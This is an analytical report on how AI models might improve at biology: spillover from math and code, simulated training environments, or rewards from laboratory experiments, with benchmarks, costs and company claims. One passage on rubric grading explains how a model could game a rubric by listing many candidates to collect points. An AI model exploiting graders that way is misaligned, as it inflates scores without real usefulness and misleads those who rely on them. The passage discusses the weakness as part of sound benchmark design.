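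Experiments on living cells take longer still. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), which reviews laboratory automation on Earth for use in orbit, describes a robotic cell-culture campaign that tested 143 conditions in 111 days, or 1.3 a day. People prepared the work, took images and confirmed the biological results. Another system transferred and cleaned cultures by itself, but someone had to replace the used vials every day. Animal studies are even slower. Lila describes getting the first primate data for one cell therapy in six months as remarkably fast, and at that speed a model would get two rounds of results a year.

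Cost also limits the number of experimental results available for training, though perhaps less than one would expect. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of automated experiments. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside researchers, whom it has to screen, at prices starting at $39 a run. A 500-step training run with 512 attempts per step needs 256,000 results. At the lowest price, these would cost about $10 million if each needed a separate laboratory run, or about $128,000 if one run could hold 78 mixtures. Complicated experiments will cost more, but a company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars could afford either amount.

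### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs wants to use nature as its reinforcement learning environment. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT and former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google Brain and DeepMind. In October 2026, Fedus was still arguing that AI should turn to the laboratory after mathematics, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

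The company announced a $300 million seed round in September 2025, which its law firm confirmed (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation* (gentic.news) later reported that the company was raising at least $500 million more at a $7.5 billion valuation. The outlet is minor and the round was still in progress, so the report does not establish that the company received the money.

Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"* reports that the company will focus first on the physical sciences. This is a sensible place to start, since materials do not need to grow and machines can measure many of their properties around the clock. The A-Lab, for instance, now runs at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson. For the same reason, success at Periodic would be little evidence about biology. It would show that physical experiments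 can train a model, but not whether experiments on living material return results fast enough to do so. Any gain in biology would be incidental transfer from materials science.

### Lila Sciences and its ten trillion tokens

Lila Sciences makes the stronger claim for biology. Its *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* says that the company's laboratories provide “real-world training rewards” and act as the largest verifier for science in the world, which is a claim to use laboratory rewards as defined here. Lila's other material is less clear. *Building the Agent-Driven Era of Science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* says that analysis “updates the model with the latest results”, which could mean new weights for the language model, new weights for a small predictive model, or just new information in a prompt.

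Lila also says it has more than 10 trillion tokens of experimentally validated scientific reasoning. A token is a word or part of a word, and Beam estimates that the whole internet holds about 15 trillion of them. The number of experiments behind Lila's tokens depends on the length of a trace, the model's written reasoning about one problem. Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, a profile for investors, says that the company had run “hundreds of thousands” of AI-driven experiments by October 2025. Taking that as 500,000 gives the following:

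| Tokens per trace (assumed) | Traces in 10 trillion tokens | Traces per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 200 |

Running one experiment per trace is therefore not feasible. At Ginkgo's rate of 72,000 mixtures a year, a billion tests would take almost 14,000 years. Lila has probably run many more experiments since October 2025, but even ten times as many would leave 200 traces per experiment at the middle trace length.

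The claim is more plausible if many traces share a result. Suppose an "experiment" means a plate with 78 different samples. Then 500,000 experiments would give 39 million results, and a billion traces would come to about 26 per result, not far from the 16 attempts per question in DeepSeek's training. On that reading, "experimentally validated" would mean that the model's answer agreed with a measurement Lila already had. Most of the training would then rely on recorded data, and the laboratory would occasionally add new questions.

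Lila's descriptions of the tokens also differ. In January, *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (Beam, 2026) described trillions of “scientific reasoning and data tokens” from a collection that included genetic sequences and molecular structures. The later interview describes the 10 trillion tokens as reasoning traces and specifically not sequences. Lila either produced many traces in between or changed what it counts.

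Tokens are a poor measure of how much a model can learn from experiments, however Lila counts them. A 10,000-token trace with a yes/no answer is marked right or wrong only once, and a blind guess would be right half the time. A correct answer also doesn't validate the reasoning behind it. In the interview, Lila's staff say that the model sometimes skips the experiment and is still right, and that its written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached the answer. They also describe reasoning that collapses into repetition during training, which is more expensive when robots are waiting for instructions. The number and variety of distinct results would be far more informative than the count of 10 trillion tokens.

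Lila reports discoveries in gene editing, drug development and catalysts, and says that its general model learns more from each sample than specialised models do. The second claim would matter for biology if true, because what the model learns from fast chemistry experiments could make up for the slowness of biological ones. But both claims come from the company, and Web Directions' summary of *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* describes Lila's benchmarks as internal, with plans to release some of them. Sacra puts Lila's total funding at $550 million and its valuation at about $1.3 billion, and says that the company planned to open a 200,000-square-foot laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the third quarter of 2026.

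An outside laboratory could test the central claim at modest cost. Lila would train two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one only on Lila's recorded results and the other on those results plus new experiments. Both copies would then design experiments on problems neither had seen, and the outside laboratory would run them without knowing which copy had designed which. If the copy trained with new experiments did no better, the robots would be valuable mainly as a source of data, and a developer could get much the same training by buying the records.

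## What the frontier developers are building and disclosing

OpenAI has disclosed much more about how it tests its models on biology than about how it trains them. In 2026 it released a specialised model for life scientists and a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Anthropic has its own wet lab. These moves fit a shift from spillover to purpose-built science training, but a company that only wanted to sell its existing models to drug companies would make many of the same moves.

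### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced the specialised model GPT‑Rosalind in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI describes it as a reasoning model with better scientific tool use and a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. OpenAI does not say whether these improvements came from reinforcement learning, more scientific text or experimental results. The closest it comes is saying that its computing power lets it “continue training, evaluating, and improving increasingly capable domain models against real scientific tasks”. Training a model against a task normally requires some way to score its attempts, so this suggests dedicated science environments. But the remark concerns what OpenAI can do in future, and GPT‑Rosalind itself may have been made differently.

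OpenAI first limited the model to approved companies in the United States and later admitted organisations elsewhere, but it has not opened the model to the public. Organisations with access must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, guard against misuse and limit the model to approved users. Anyone can connect OpenAI's general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools through a free plugin.

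The launch results were mixed. On LABBench2, a test of practical research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 kinds of task. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences for a second test, which compared GPT-Rosalind's results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what sequences do and around the 84th at generating new ones.

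Those percentiles are less impressive than they look because they reflect GPT-Rosalind's best of ten attempts. The best of ten randomly drawn human scores would fall at about the 91st percentile on average. GPT-Rosalind scored slightly above that on one task and slightly below it on the other, roughly what a typical expert would achieve with ten tries. The result would be more impressive if each human score was also the best of several attempts.

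OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an updated version of the model that combines the coding and tool use of the general model GPT-5.5 with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI probably built the update on GPT-5.5 or a similar model, though it does not say so.

### How OpenAI scores biology

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, is the broadest of the new benchmarks. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. Each task resembles a request a scientist might make to a colleague, and about half require the model to use an attached file, such as a figure or a table of results. The model may search the internet but can answer each task only once.

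A grader then checks the answer against a rubric, a list of about 25 criteria that each carry points. The score is

$$s = \frac{\text{points awarded}}{\text{points available}}$$

and a response passes if $s \ge 0.7$. An answer that earns 34 of 50 points therefore scores 68% and fails. GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time.

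OpenAI researcher Joy Jiao, who told Scientific American that designing the best experiment has no right answer, helped create LifeSciBench. Its rubrics partly get around this problem, because experts may be unable to name the best experiment but still agree on what a good proposal must include. Tasks without a verifiable answer needed at least 90% agreement among reviewers. The rubrics let OpenAI score experimental design without running an experiment, but the score measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about what would happen in the lab.

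OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark of 129 data-analysis problems, each of which gives an agent a messy dataset, some background and a quantity to estimate. The data are simulated, so OpenAI knows the true answer and a program can grade the result. OpenAI adjusts each problem until different sensible methods all give an accepted answer and plausible mistakes do not. This addresses the trouble LatchBio had with graders that could reject a sound analysis. However, simulated data contain only the irregularities the designers thought to include.

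OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. Its 100 tasks require agents to interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. Everyday results include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas researchers choose the charts and images in published papers for their clarity. The tasks are therefore closer to what a scientist faces in the lab when working out what went wrong.

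Two other tests draw on private laboratory records. OpenAI's LabWorkBench tests whether a model can link changes scientists made to a laboratory procedure with the results. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* introduces BenchBench-Protocol, a test from the laboratory software company Benchling that uses thousands of real experiments to measure how well models troubleshoot and improve procedures.

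### From benchmark to training environment

GeneBench-Pro already has all the parts of a training environment. Each problem comes with data files, an isolated workspace with scientific software, and an automatic grader. Because a simulator produces the data, OpenAI could presumably generate many variants of each problem by changing the simulator's settings. To train a model on these problems with reinforcement learning, OpenAI would only have to let it attempt them repeatedly and use the grades to update its weights.

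LifeSciBench would need more work, but its partial credit would help with the dead zone, where every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and earns 45%, 50%, 60% and 65% of the points. All four fail, so a pass/fail reward gives each an advantage of zero. If the reward is instead the share of points earned, the mean is 55% and the standard deviation is about 7.9 points, so GRPO assigns advantages of about −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. The model can then learn from tasks it never passes. Every model Liu and colleagues tested failed every attempt at 171 of the 750 tasks, but many of those tasks may still offer partial credit.

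Rubrics are also easier to exploit than a program that checks a number. If a rubric awards three points for each of five good candidates and does not penalise bad ones, a model that lists 30 candidates could collect all 15 points, while a careful scientist who recommends the best two would get six. Liu and colleagues allow rubrics to penalise unwanted content, which helps if the rubric's writers anticipate the trick. OpenAI cites sensitivity to long answers as a weakness of rubric grading and a reason to grade GeneBench-Pro with a program.

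None of this means that OpenAI trained on its benchmarks. Doing so would make the scores useless, and a few hundred tasks are too few to teach a broad skill. OpenAI would more likely train on similar tasks and keep the benchmark for testing. It says it designed LifeSciBench to “measure and continuously improve” GPT-Rosalind's real-world impact, which it could do through such training or just by using the scores to choose between versions of the model.

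Even if the training tasks are separate from the test, a model may learn what the experts who write the test like to see in an answer if the same kind of expert writes both. Its score would then rise faster than its usefulness in a laboratory that works differently.

### Paying the experts

Developers publish little about what they spend on science environments, but LifeSciBench shows how much skilled labour such tasks take. OpenAI hired the writers and reviewers through the company Tacit, whose staff are among the paper's authors. Accepted tasks went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six automated review cycles, and then 453 other specialists assessed the benchmark. Liu and colleagues say the experts were paid but do not say how much.

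As a rough estimate, if each task took 20 hours of expert time at $200 an hour, it would cost $4,000, and all 750 would cost $3 million. That is close to the $2.9 million estimate that METR cites for another leading biology benchmark. The science portion of DeepSeek-R1's training set has about 22,000 questions, and producing that many at the same price would cost $88 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but it would have a strong reason to look for cheaper sources, such as questions generated from papers or simulated data.

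Reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours to solve a typical GeneBench-Pro problem. At the $200 hourly rate OpenAI assumes, that comes to $4,000 to $8,000, while an AI agent's attempt costs several dollars. The true saving is smaller than those figures suggest, because an agent that solves fewer than a third of the problems still needs someone to find out which answers are right.

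Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a larger sum of up to £200 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain on top of £100 million from the government. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The commitment shows that both companies take biology seriously, but not how much they spend on training environments.

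### Anthropic's wet lab

Anthropic confirmed in September 2026 that it has a wet lab, and it has also bought Coefficient Bio, a life-science company. Owning a lab would make it easier to use laboratory results as training rewards, because the developer could choose experiments that suit training and would not have to wait for a contractor. However, Anthropic could also use the lab to test whether Claude's designs work, produce private results for benchmarks or study how much a model helps people at the bench. Similarly, a company can buy a life-science firm for its staff, software or data.

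The laboratory's capacity would be a better clue than its existence. A long training run would need about 250,000 results, which would require extensive automation and measurements that machines can make quickly. A few scientists working by hand could produce a valuable private test set, but not enough results to provide the rewards for that run.

### Specialised models against general ones

Comparing GPT-Rosalind with OpenAI's general models is the closest thing available to a natural experiment on dedicated science training. Liu and colleagues tested five models on LifeSciBench.

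| Model | Average share of points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to about 78 tasks, far too many to be due to chance. But GPT-Rosalind had the highest average score on only 386 of the 750 tasks, so on nearly half of them at least one general model did as well or better.

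The gains were also uneven. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-Rosalind earned about 8 percentage points more credit on criteria for designing experiments and about 9 more on those for explaining mechanisms, but only 0.1 more on those for generating a construct. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind's pass rate was 45.1% on tasks with text alone and 28.1% on those with attached files or links. Training with expert rubrics could plausibly improve a model's scientific judgment without making its designs more exact, but so could training on more scientific text.

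Results on OpenAI's other tests help show where specialisation mattered. Because GPT-5.5's starting score varied between tests, the last column below gives the share of the gap between that score and a perfect score that GPT-Rosalind closed.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Missing score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory procedures (LabWorkBench) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 17% |
| General life-science research (LifeSciBench) | 25.7% | 36.1% | 14% |
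| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 3% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology (GeneBench) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 2% |

Specialisation improved performance most on laboratory procedures and hardly at all on quantitative analysis, which depends heavily on programming and statistics. General models have improved quickly at analysis. On GeneBench-Pro, the harder successor to GeneBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning level, nearly six times as many as GPT-5.2. With a mode that uses more computing power, it solved 31.5%.

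This is roughly the pattern to expect if mathematics and code help biology mainly through data analysis, while laboratory judgment needs its own training. The evidence is thin, though. GPT-5.5 was already a strong programmer, so specialisation may have had little room to improve results on GeneBench. The explanation would be more convincing if GPT-6 Astra, the stronger general model that followed GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out to have gained little on the laboratory procedures in LabWorkBench.

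BioBasicsBench also tests skills close to laboratory work, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither is sold as a biology model, so interpretation of laboratory data can evidently improve without a specialised release. The improvement could come from spillover, but OpenAI could also have trained Astra on the kinds of science tasks it used for GPT-Rosalind.

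The later results on medicinal chemistry are more dramatic. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit on MedChemBench, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. The gap to full credit shrank by 60% from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score may not be comparable with the 27.5% earned by the specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI does not say that the two results used the same questions or scoring. The general model's score more than doubled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the test changed.

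Some of Astra's gain came from a formal skill that many of the problems require, which is reading a drawing of a molecule and writing down its structure exactly. In one example, Astra rebuilt a large ring correctly in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten. Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for structures but about half for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties. A computer can check a structure instantly, so a dedicated training environment for this skill would take little compute to run. However, better general reasoning or image reading could produce the same improvement.

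Reilly and colleagues independently tested frontier models on *LabBench* through their company, Gamow Labs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied, with 95% intervals of 34–48% and 33–49%, but Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Opus took 35. The results showed a weakness in choosing what to do next, which Astra also had on MedChemBench. *LabBench* included no specialist life-science model, so it cannot show whether dedicated training would fix this weakness.

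### What the comparison can establish

The comparison between GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 is reasonable evidence that OpenAI can make a model better at life-science work without waiting for its next general model. The comparison between generations shows that general models can also improve a lot. Neither comparison shows how much of any improvement came from dedicated science environments.

The main obstacle is that a model described as "general" may still have had dedicated biology training. GPT-6 Astra could have been trained on more biology tasks than the specialist GPT-Rosalind if OpenAI added the specialist's training tasks to those for its next general model. That would be sensible, and it would make the progress of general models evidence for dedicated training and against spillover. The models may also differ in size, pretraining data and the amount of computing they use per question.

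OpenAI ran most of these tests on its own models, which Liu and colleagues ask readers to keep in mind. This matters particularly for LifeSciBench, because OpenAI designed it to help improve the model that ranked first. On GeneBench-Pro, the bias may work against OpenAI. Its researchers used GPT models to make the problems harder, which could have lowered those models' scores in particular, yet competitors' models at best matched the GPT models of the same period. OpenAI has published ten of the GeneBench-Pro problems and plans to give 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

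MedChemBench draws on 117 published papers and patents, and OpenAI cannot rule out that models saw some of them in training. LabWorkBench avoids this problem by using proprietary data, which makes it one of OpenAI's more trustworthy comparisons. It is also the comparison where GPT-Rosalind recovered the largest share of the missing score.

On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI found that leading open models such as GLM 5.2 trail GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by much more than their coding scores would predict. If coding skill spilled over fully into biological analysis, models with similar coding scores should do about equally well on it, so something else must contribute. Purpose-built science training is one candidate. Another is that the open models' developers tuned them closely to coding tests, as OpenAI implies by describing these models as more specialised for coding.

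### Training on laboratory results

Public information about how OpenAI and Anthropic train on laboratory results amounts to the following:

- Disclosed: OpenAI has a specialised life-science model and a benchmark designed to help improve it. It also tests models against proprietary results from real laboratory procedures.
- Disclosed: OpenAI used laboratory results for closed-loop experimentation in its project with Ginkgo.
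- Disclosed: Anthropic has a wet lab and has bought a life-science company.
- Inferred: OpenAI probably trains on dedicated science tasks, given its remark about training models against scientific tasks and GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5.
- Inferred: recorded experiments probably supply some of the answers, because a developer can reuse them at almost no cost.
- Unknown: whether either company has used a laboratory reward to train a frontier model.
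- Unknown: how much biology went into the reinforcement learning of general models such as GPT-6 Astra, and whether it included tasks first written for GPT-Rosalind.
- Unknown: whether results from Anthropic's wet lab reach Claude's training, and how many results the lab can produce.

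## Which source of gains is likely to dominate

No developer has published the ablations that would show where past gains in biology came from, so forecasts about future gains rest on argument. One forecast is that spillover from mathematics and code will remain the main source. Another is that science environments without a laboratory will replace it, and a third is that rewards based on laboratory results will matter most.

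### More spillover

The argument for spillover is that developers will keep training heavily on mathematics and code, because answers are easy to check and programming tools sell. If better reasoning carries over to biology, and weak reasoning is most of what still holds models back there, models will improve at biology whether or not anyone builds tasks for it.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, comes close to this view. It credits better reasoning with helping AI agents find results buried in old papers, connect distant fields and catch their own mistakes. Thang Luong, who led the company's work on an AI mathematician, calls mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science", though he is referring more to methods for checking answers than to skills that transfer on their own.

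In one example from the essay, Gary Peltz at Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. Only two of the five worked in tests on human liver cells, and the agent had picked both. With so few drugs this is weak evidence, since random picking would put both successes among the agent's three 30% of the time. DeepMind also doesn't say how much biology went into training the underlying model.

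The experience of Periodic Labs is better evidence for the value of general reasoning. 机器之心 reports that soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could interpret and asked for help. If even a company built around experiments has trouble interpreting its data, better general reasoning would help a lot.

The best objection comes from LatchBio's Kenny Workman, who argues, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of his talk, that knowing biology and writing code are not enough, and that nobody could trust the frontier models of the time to draw conclusions from real data without focused training. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 on laboratory procedures fits his argument. Google DeepMind also concedes that agents have made it much easier to come up with ideas, but not yet to test them. Spillover could therefore lead to ever more plausible proposals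 without providing a better way to test which are true.

### Practice without a laboratory

People who expect dedicated training environments to become the main source of gains must assume that results are easy to check, that models can practise the skills they lack on recorded or simulated results, and that this practice carries over to real work.

The first premise is the safest. *ChemWorld* (2026), which builds simulated chemistry laboratories, points out that a physical experiment is hard to restart from exactly the same state, which makes GRPO's comparisons between attempts less reliable. The record so far also favours software. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found only nine systems that close the loop from hypothesis to result, seven of them through a program or other mechanical check. Only one, a materials system older than today's language models, had outside validation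 from physical experiments.

The second premise also has decent evidence behind it. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), an agent searches 160,000 candidates for the best one, with 15 rounds of four noisy measurements each. It must decide when to repeat a promising measurement and when to try something new, and language models divide their measurements badly between the two. A model can practice this kind of experimental judgment in a simulator. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) sets a similar problem in six campaigns, two of them in biology. The agent can measure at most 11% of the candidates, and a program grades the predictive model the agent delivers. Both benchmarks would need little change to become training environments.

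*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested whether this kind of training helps. On recorded genetic screens, general models used earlier results to choose their next experiments, but a system trained specifically to adapt to results did better.

New tasks may also become easier to create. PhAI Labs (2026), a start-up, turns researchers' requests and corrections into tasks with rubrics, which it used to train a four-billion-parameter model in three cycles of 20 updates. If that works at scale, scientists would produce training tasks through their ordinary work. The scores would still reflect those scientists' beliefs, which experiments would not always confirm.

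The third premise is the weak one. *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, by the AI drug-discovery company Owkin, reports that after a single pass through the training data, Owkin's model began to propose the same biological target for every cancer. Owkin blames a lack of variety among the model's attempts, and found that it needed to keep a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Gaps in the scientific record are harder to fix than this failure. In the interview that 机器之心 covers, Fedus complains that published results are noisy, leave out crucial details and almost never include failures. He was talking about materials, but biologists seldom publish failures either, so a model trained on published results may learn to predict that most experiments work.

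AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much AI can predict from good experimental data. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, attributes its success partly to structures that biologists had worked out over decades, when a single one could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold used those structures to predict more than 200 million others. Few questions in biology have comparable data. Some companies are now deliberately building datasets. Leash Biosciences, for example, has raised $11 million and, according to *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов*, plans to extend its experiments beyond how molecules bind to proteins.

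### Rewards from nature

The founders of AI-for-science companies argue that the published record will run out. Fedus says a model can read every paper, discard the claims that conflict and run simulations, but without experiments it can only keep reasoning. Periodic calls its alternative a "physical reward function", as quoted in Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. Lila Sciences likewise says that every hypothesis is "graded by reality" in its laboratories before the model tries again. Lila trains reasoning models, including Nvidia's open ones, on results from several sciences at once, hoping that a model that learns to break chemistry problems into parts will do the same in biology.

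Academic work supports the same conclusion. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that revised its molecular designs over five rounds of laboratory results, dropping weak patterns, returning to some it had abandoned, and ending with a rule it could reuse. Investors are interested too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reports that Weil's company is valued at $865 million and will build an automated laboratory for drug chemistry. But such a laboratory could be a good business without training a language model.

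Zitnik's view falls somewhere between this forecast and the previous one. She wants AI scientists that reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. She describes today's loop between hypothesis and experiment as still often anecdotal. But her verifiers include computational tools as well as laboratories and clinics. Scientists choose which experiments to run, while the AI keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. The AI could learn from such a record without any change to its weights. Her lab also works on what it calls biomedical world models, which simulate how living systems respond to interventions.

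Google DeepMind offers both the best argument for expecting gains from laboratories and a reason to doubt it. Its essay describes a validation bottleneck in which AI has made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them still takes slow, expensive physical work, and the gap is widening in most fields. Automated laboratories could help, but they suit only some fields, are expensive and at an early stage, and cannot make cells grow faster.

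A bottleneck in validation need not be a bottleneck in training, though. A drug company has to test the molecule it wants to sell, but a developer can train a model on any question that improves the skill, including one answered 20 years ago. The founders are probably right that experiments will become more valuable as ideas multiply, but new experiments may not be the best use of a training budget.

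There is also little evidence that models gain much from repeated rounds of results. In Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), agents that received results as they went found 166–185% more of the relevant genes than random selection. That is a weak baseline, since a model could beat random selection using prior knowledge alone. *Biology-in-the-loop* made a fairer comparison by hiding the results from the models, and all of them performed worse.

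*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) reports a harder test. Zeng and Luo replayed 36 recorded protein experiments, with a language model adjusting a small predictor and choosing what to measure next, 96 measurements at a time for six rounds. The main measure was how well the predictor ranked unseen protein variants. Its rank correlation was about 0.53 when the model received feedback every round and about 0.54 when the model gave a single recommendation at the start. The two approaches were also level at finding the best variants. Zeng and Luo warn that the test can't rule out a small benefit from the feedback.

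None of these studies changed the language model's weights, so none tests a laboratory reward. Periodic's first model, Neon, comes closer to doing so. 机器之心 reports that Neon has about a trillion parameters, was trained further on the company's own laboratory data, and interprets X-ray patterns from materials. Periodic says Neon beats GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic built. If so, private measurements are useful for training, but the company could have collected all of them before training began.

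### What a dollar of training buys

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see:

$$\text{value per dollar} = \frac{\text{verdicts}}{\text{dollar}} \times \frac{\text{information}}{\text{verdict}} \times \text{relevance}$$

A verdict on a yes/no question that the model gets right half the time carries at most one bit of information. If the check errs at random a fraction $e$ of the time, the verdict carries

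$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e) \log_2 (1-e)$$

bits, or about half a bit when $e$ is 10%. Relevance is the share of what the model learns that carries over to the target skill, which here is designing biology experiments. Every number below is an assumption, and the costs cover both the model's attempt and the check.

| Path | Verdicts per dollar | Bits per verdict | Relevance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
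| Mathematics and code | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Environments without a laboratory | 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Laboratory rewards | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Environments rank first on these numbers, and would still do so if some of the assumptions changed a good deal. Instruments often return a measurement rather than a yes or no, so a laboratory result might carry two bits instead of half a bit. That would raise the laboratory's value to 2.0, still below that of environments. If only the price changed, it would have to fall more than fivefold, to below 20 cents a result, for laboratories to rank first.

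The ranking depends most on relevance, which nobody has measured well. Mathematics overtakes environments if an environment's verdict is less than four times as relevant as a mathematical one. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, science questions raised a small model's exam score three times as much as the same number of mathematics questions did. With half as many verdicts per dollar as mathematics, environments would lead by only 1.5 to 1, and exam questions are very different from experimental design.

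Laboratory results must be more than 50 times as relevant as results from simulated environments to produce larger gains. That seems unlikely for designs that resemble earlier ones. But where a simulator is consistently wrong, training on it teaches a model nothing or makes it worse, so laboratory testing is better at almost any cost. The better source therefore depends on whether the skill falls within what scientists have already measured.

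The model leaves out diminishing returns and time. It also counts training that developers would do anyway as a cost of gains in biology. A company that trains on mathematics and code to sell programming tools gets the spillover at no extra cost, so spillover could supply most of the gains in biology even while the next dollar spent on biology produces a larger gain in a dedicated environment.

### Different sources for different skills

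Relevance varies so much between skills that no single path is likely to win everywhere.

Pretraining and spillover should remain the main sources of gains in recall and reasoning, with some contribution from training environments with answer keys. Laboratory rewards are a poor way to teach facts, because one experiment yields about one fact, and a model can learn it just as well by reading the result.

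Early gains in data analysis should come from spillover, since so much of the work is programming. Later gains should come from training environments, because the remaining errors are more likely to involve judgment, such as whether an odd reading is a discovery or a fault, and expert-built tasks can train that. Models may need private data to handle unusual instruments, as Neon suggests.

Design probably splits into planning experiments and predicting what untried designs will do. A model can practise planning a series of experiments, with the right controls and a sensible use of the budget, on recorded or simulated results. Laboratory rewards have their best chance in prediction, where they could become decisive before 2030 in narrow areas with quick measurements and new designs. For experimental design in general, environments look more likely to lead.

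Bench execution depends on who does the work. A model can only advise a person, and a model that answers questions well may still give poor advice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study of a specialised type of microscope in which models' scores on questions did not reliably predict how well they could run the instrument. Google DeepMind reports that scientists now write some of their practical knowledge into instruction files for agents, which helps with whatever they can put into words.

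For robotic handling, some mixture of simulation and physical practice is likely to be the main source of gains, and mathematics should matter least. A robot can learn from its own movements because it gets feedback within seconds on whether a vial has gone into its holder, even if the biological result takes a day. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had an AI agent develop robot skills in simulation and refine them on real equipment, where force sensors guided insertions too fine for the camera. The demonstration made tiny light-emitting crystals in 96 wells and involved no living material.

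### A few experiments and a simulator

The same mixture may suit design. At a dollar each, 10,000 laboratory results would cost $10,000. Used directly as rewards, they would be enough for about 20 updates of the size DeepSeek used. A developer could instead use them to fit a soft verifier, which could score millions of attempts.

Zeng and Luo's experiment gives an idea of how accurate such a verifier might be. With 384 to 672 randomly chosen measurements per protein, the default predictor reached a rank correlation of about 0.54. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the predictor would rank the better of two variants higher about 69% of the time. Letting a language model adjust the predictor raised the correlation to 0.57. A verifier like this could train a model that starts near chance, for under $700 a protein at the assumed price. But it covers only small changes to proteins that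 someone has already measured, and its errors would be consistent.

New experiments can correct those errors. Training helps find them because it pushes the model towards whatever the simulator overrates. In the bread example, baking 20 of the recipes the trained model produces most often would reveal the problem with rye immediately, while 20 random recipes might contain no rye. The developer can then refit the simulator and continue training.

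Testing only the variants a predictor rates highest, however, can make it less accurate overall. When Zeng and Luo switched from random measurements to ones chosen for high or uncertain predictions, the predictor recovered 41% of the best variants instead of 36%, but the correlation between its predictions and the measurements across all variants fell from 0.57 to 0.52. A developer who wants accurate predictions for ordinary designs as well as exceptional ones should test some designs at random.

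Lila already trains its agents with simulations as well as experiments, and Periodic combines language models, physical simulation and a laboratory. In these setups, the soft verifier provides nearly all the rewards, but the laboratory limits the quality of those rewards. This seems the most likely way for laboratories to influence biology training before 2030, mostly through recorded data and simulators.

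### Signs to watch

Neither Google DeepMind nor Lila Sciences puts a date on its expectations or names a result that would prove them wrong. The survey of superforecasters before the Active Site trial did have clear terms, but it concerned one trial and not where later gains would come from. Forecasters could settle more of the argument with questions like these:

- By the end of 2028, will a frontier developer publish an ablation in which a model trained without any biology tasks keeps more than half of the gain on a named biology benchmark?
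- By the end of 2030, will a frontier developer report that it updated a general model's weights with scores from at least 100,000 new biological measurements?

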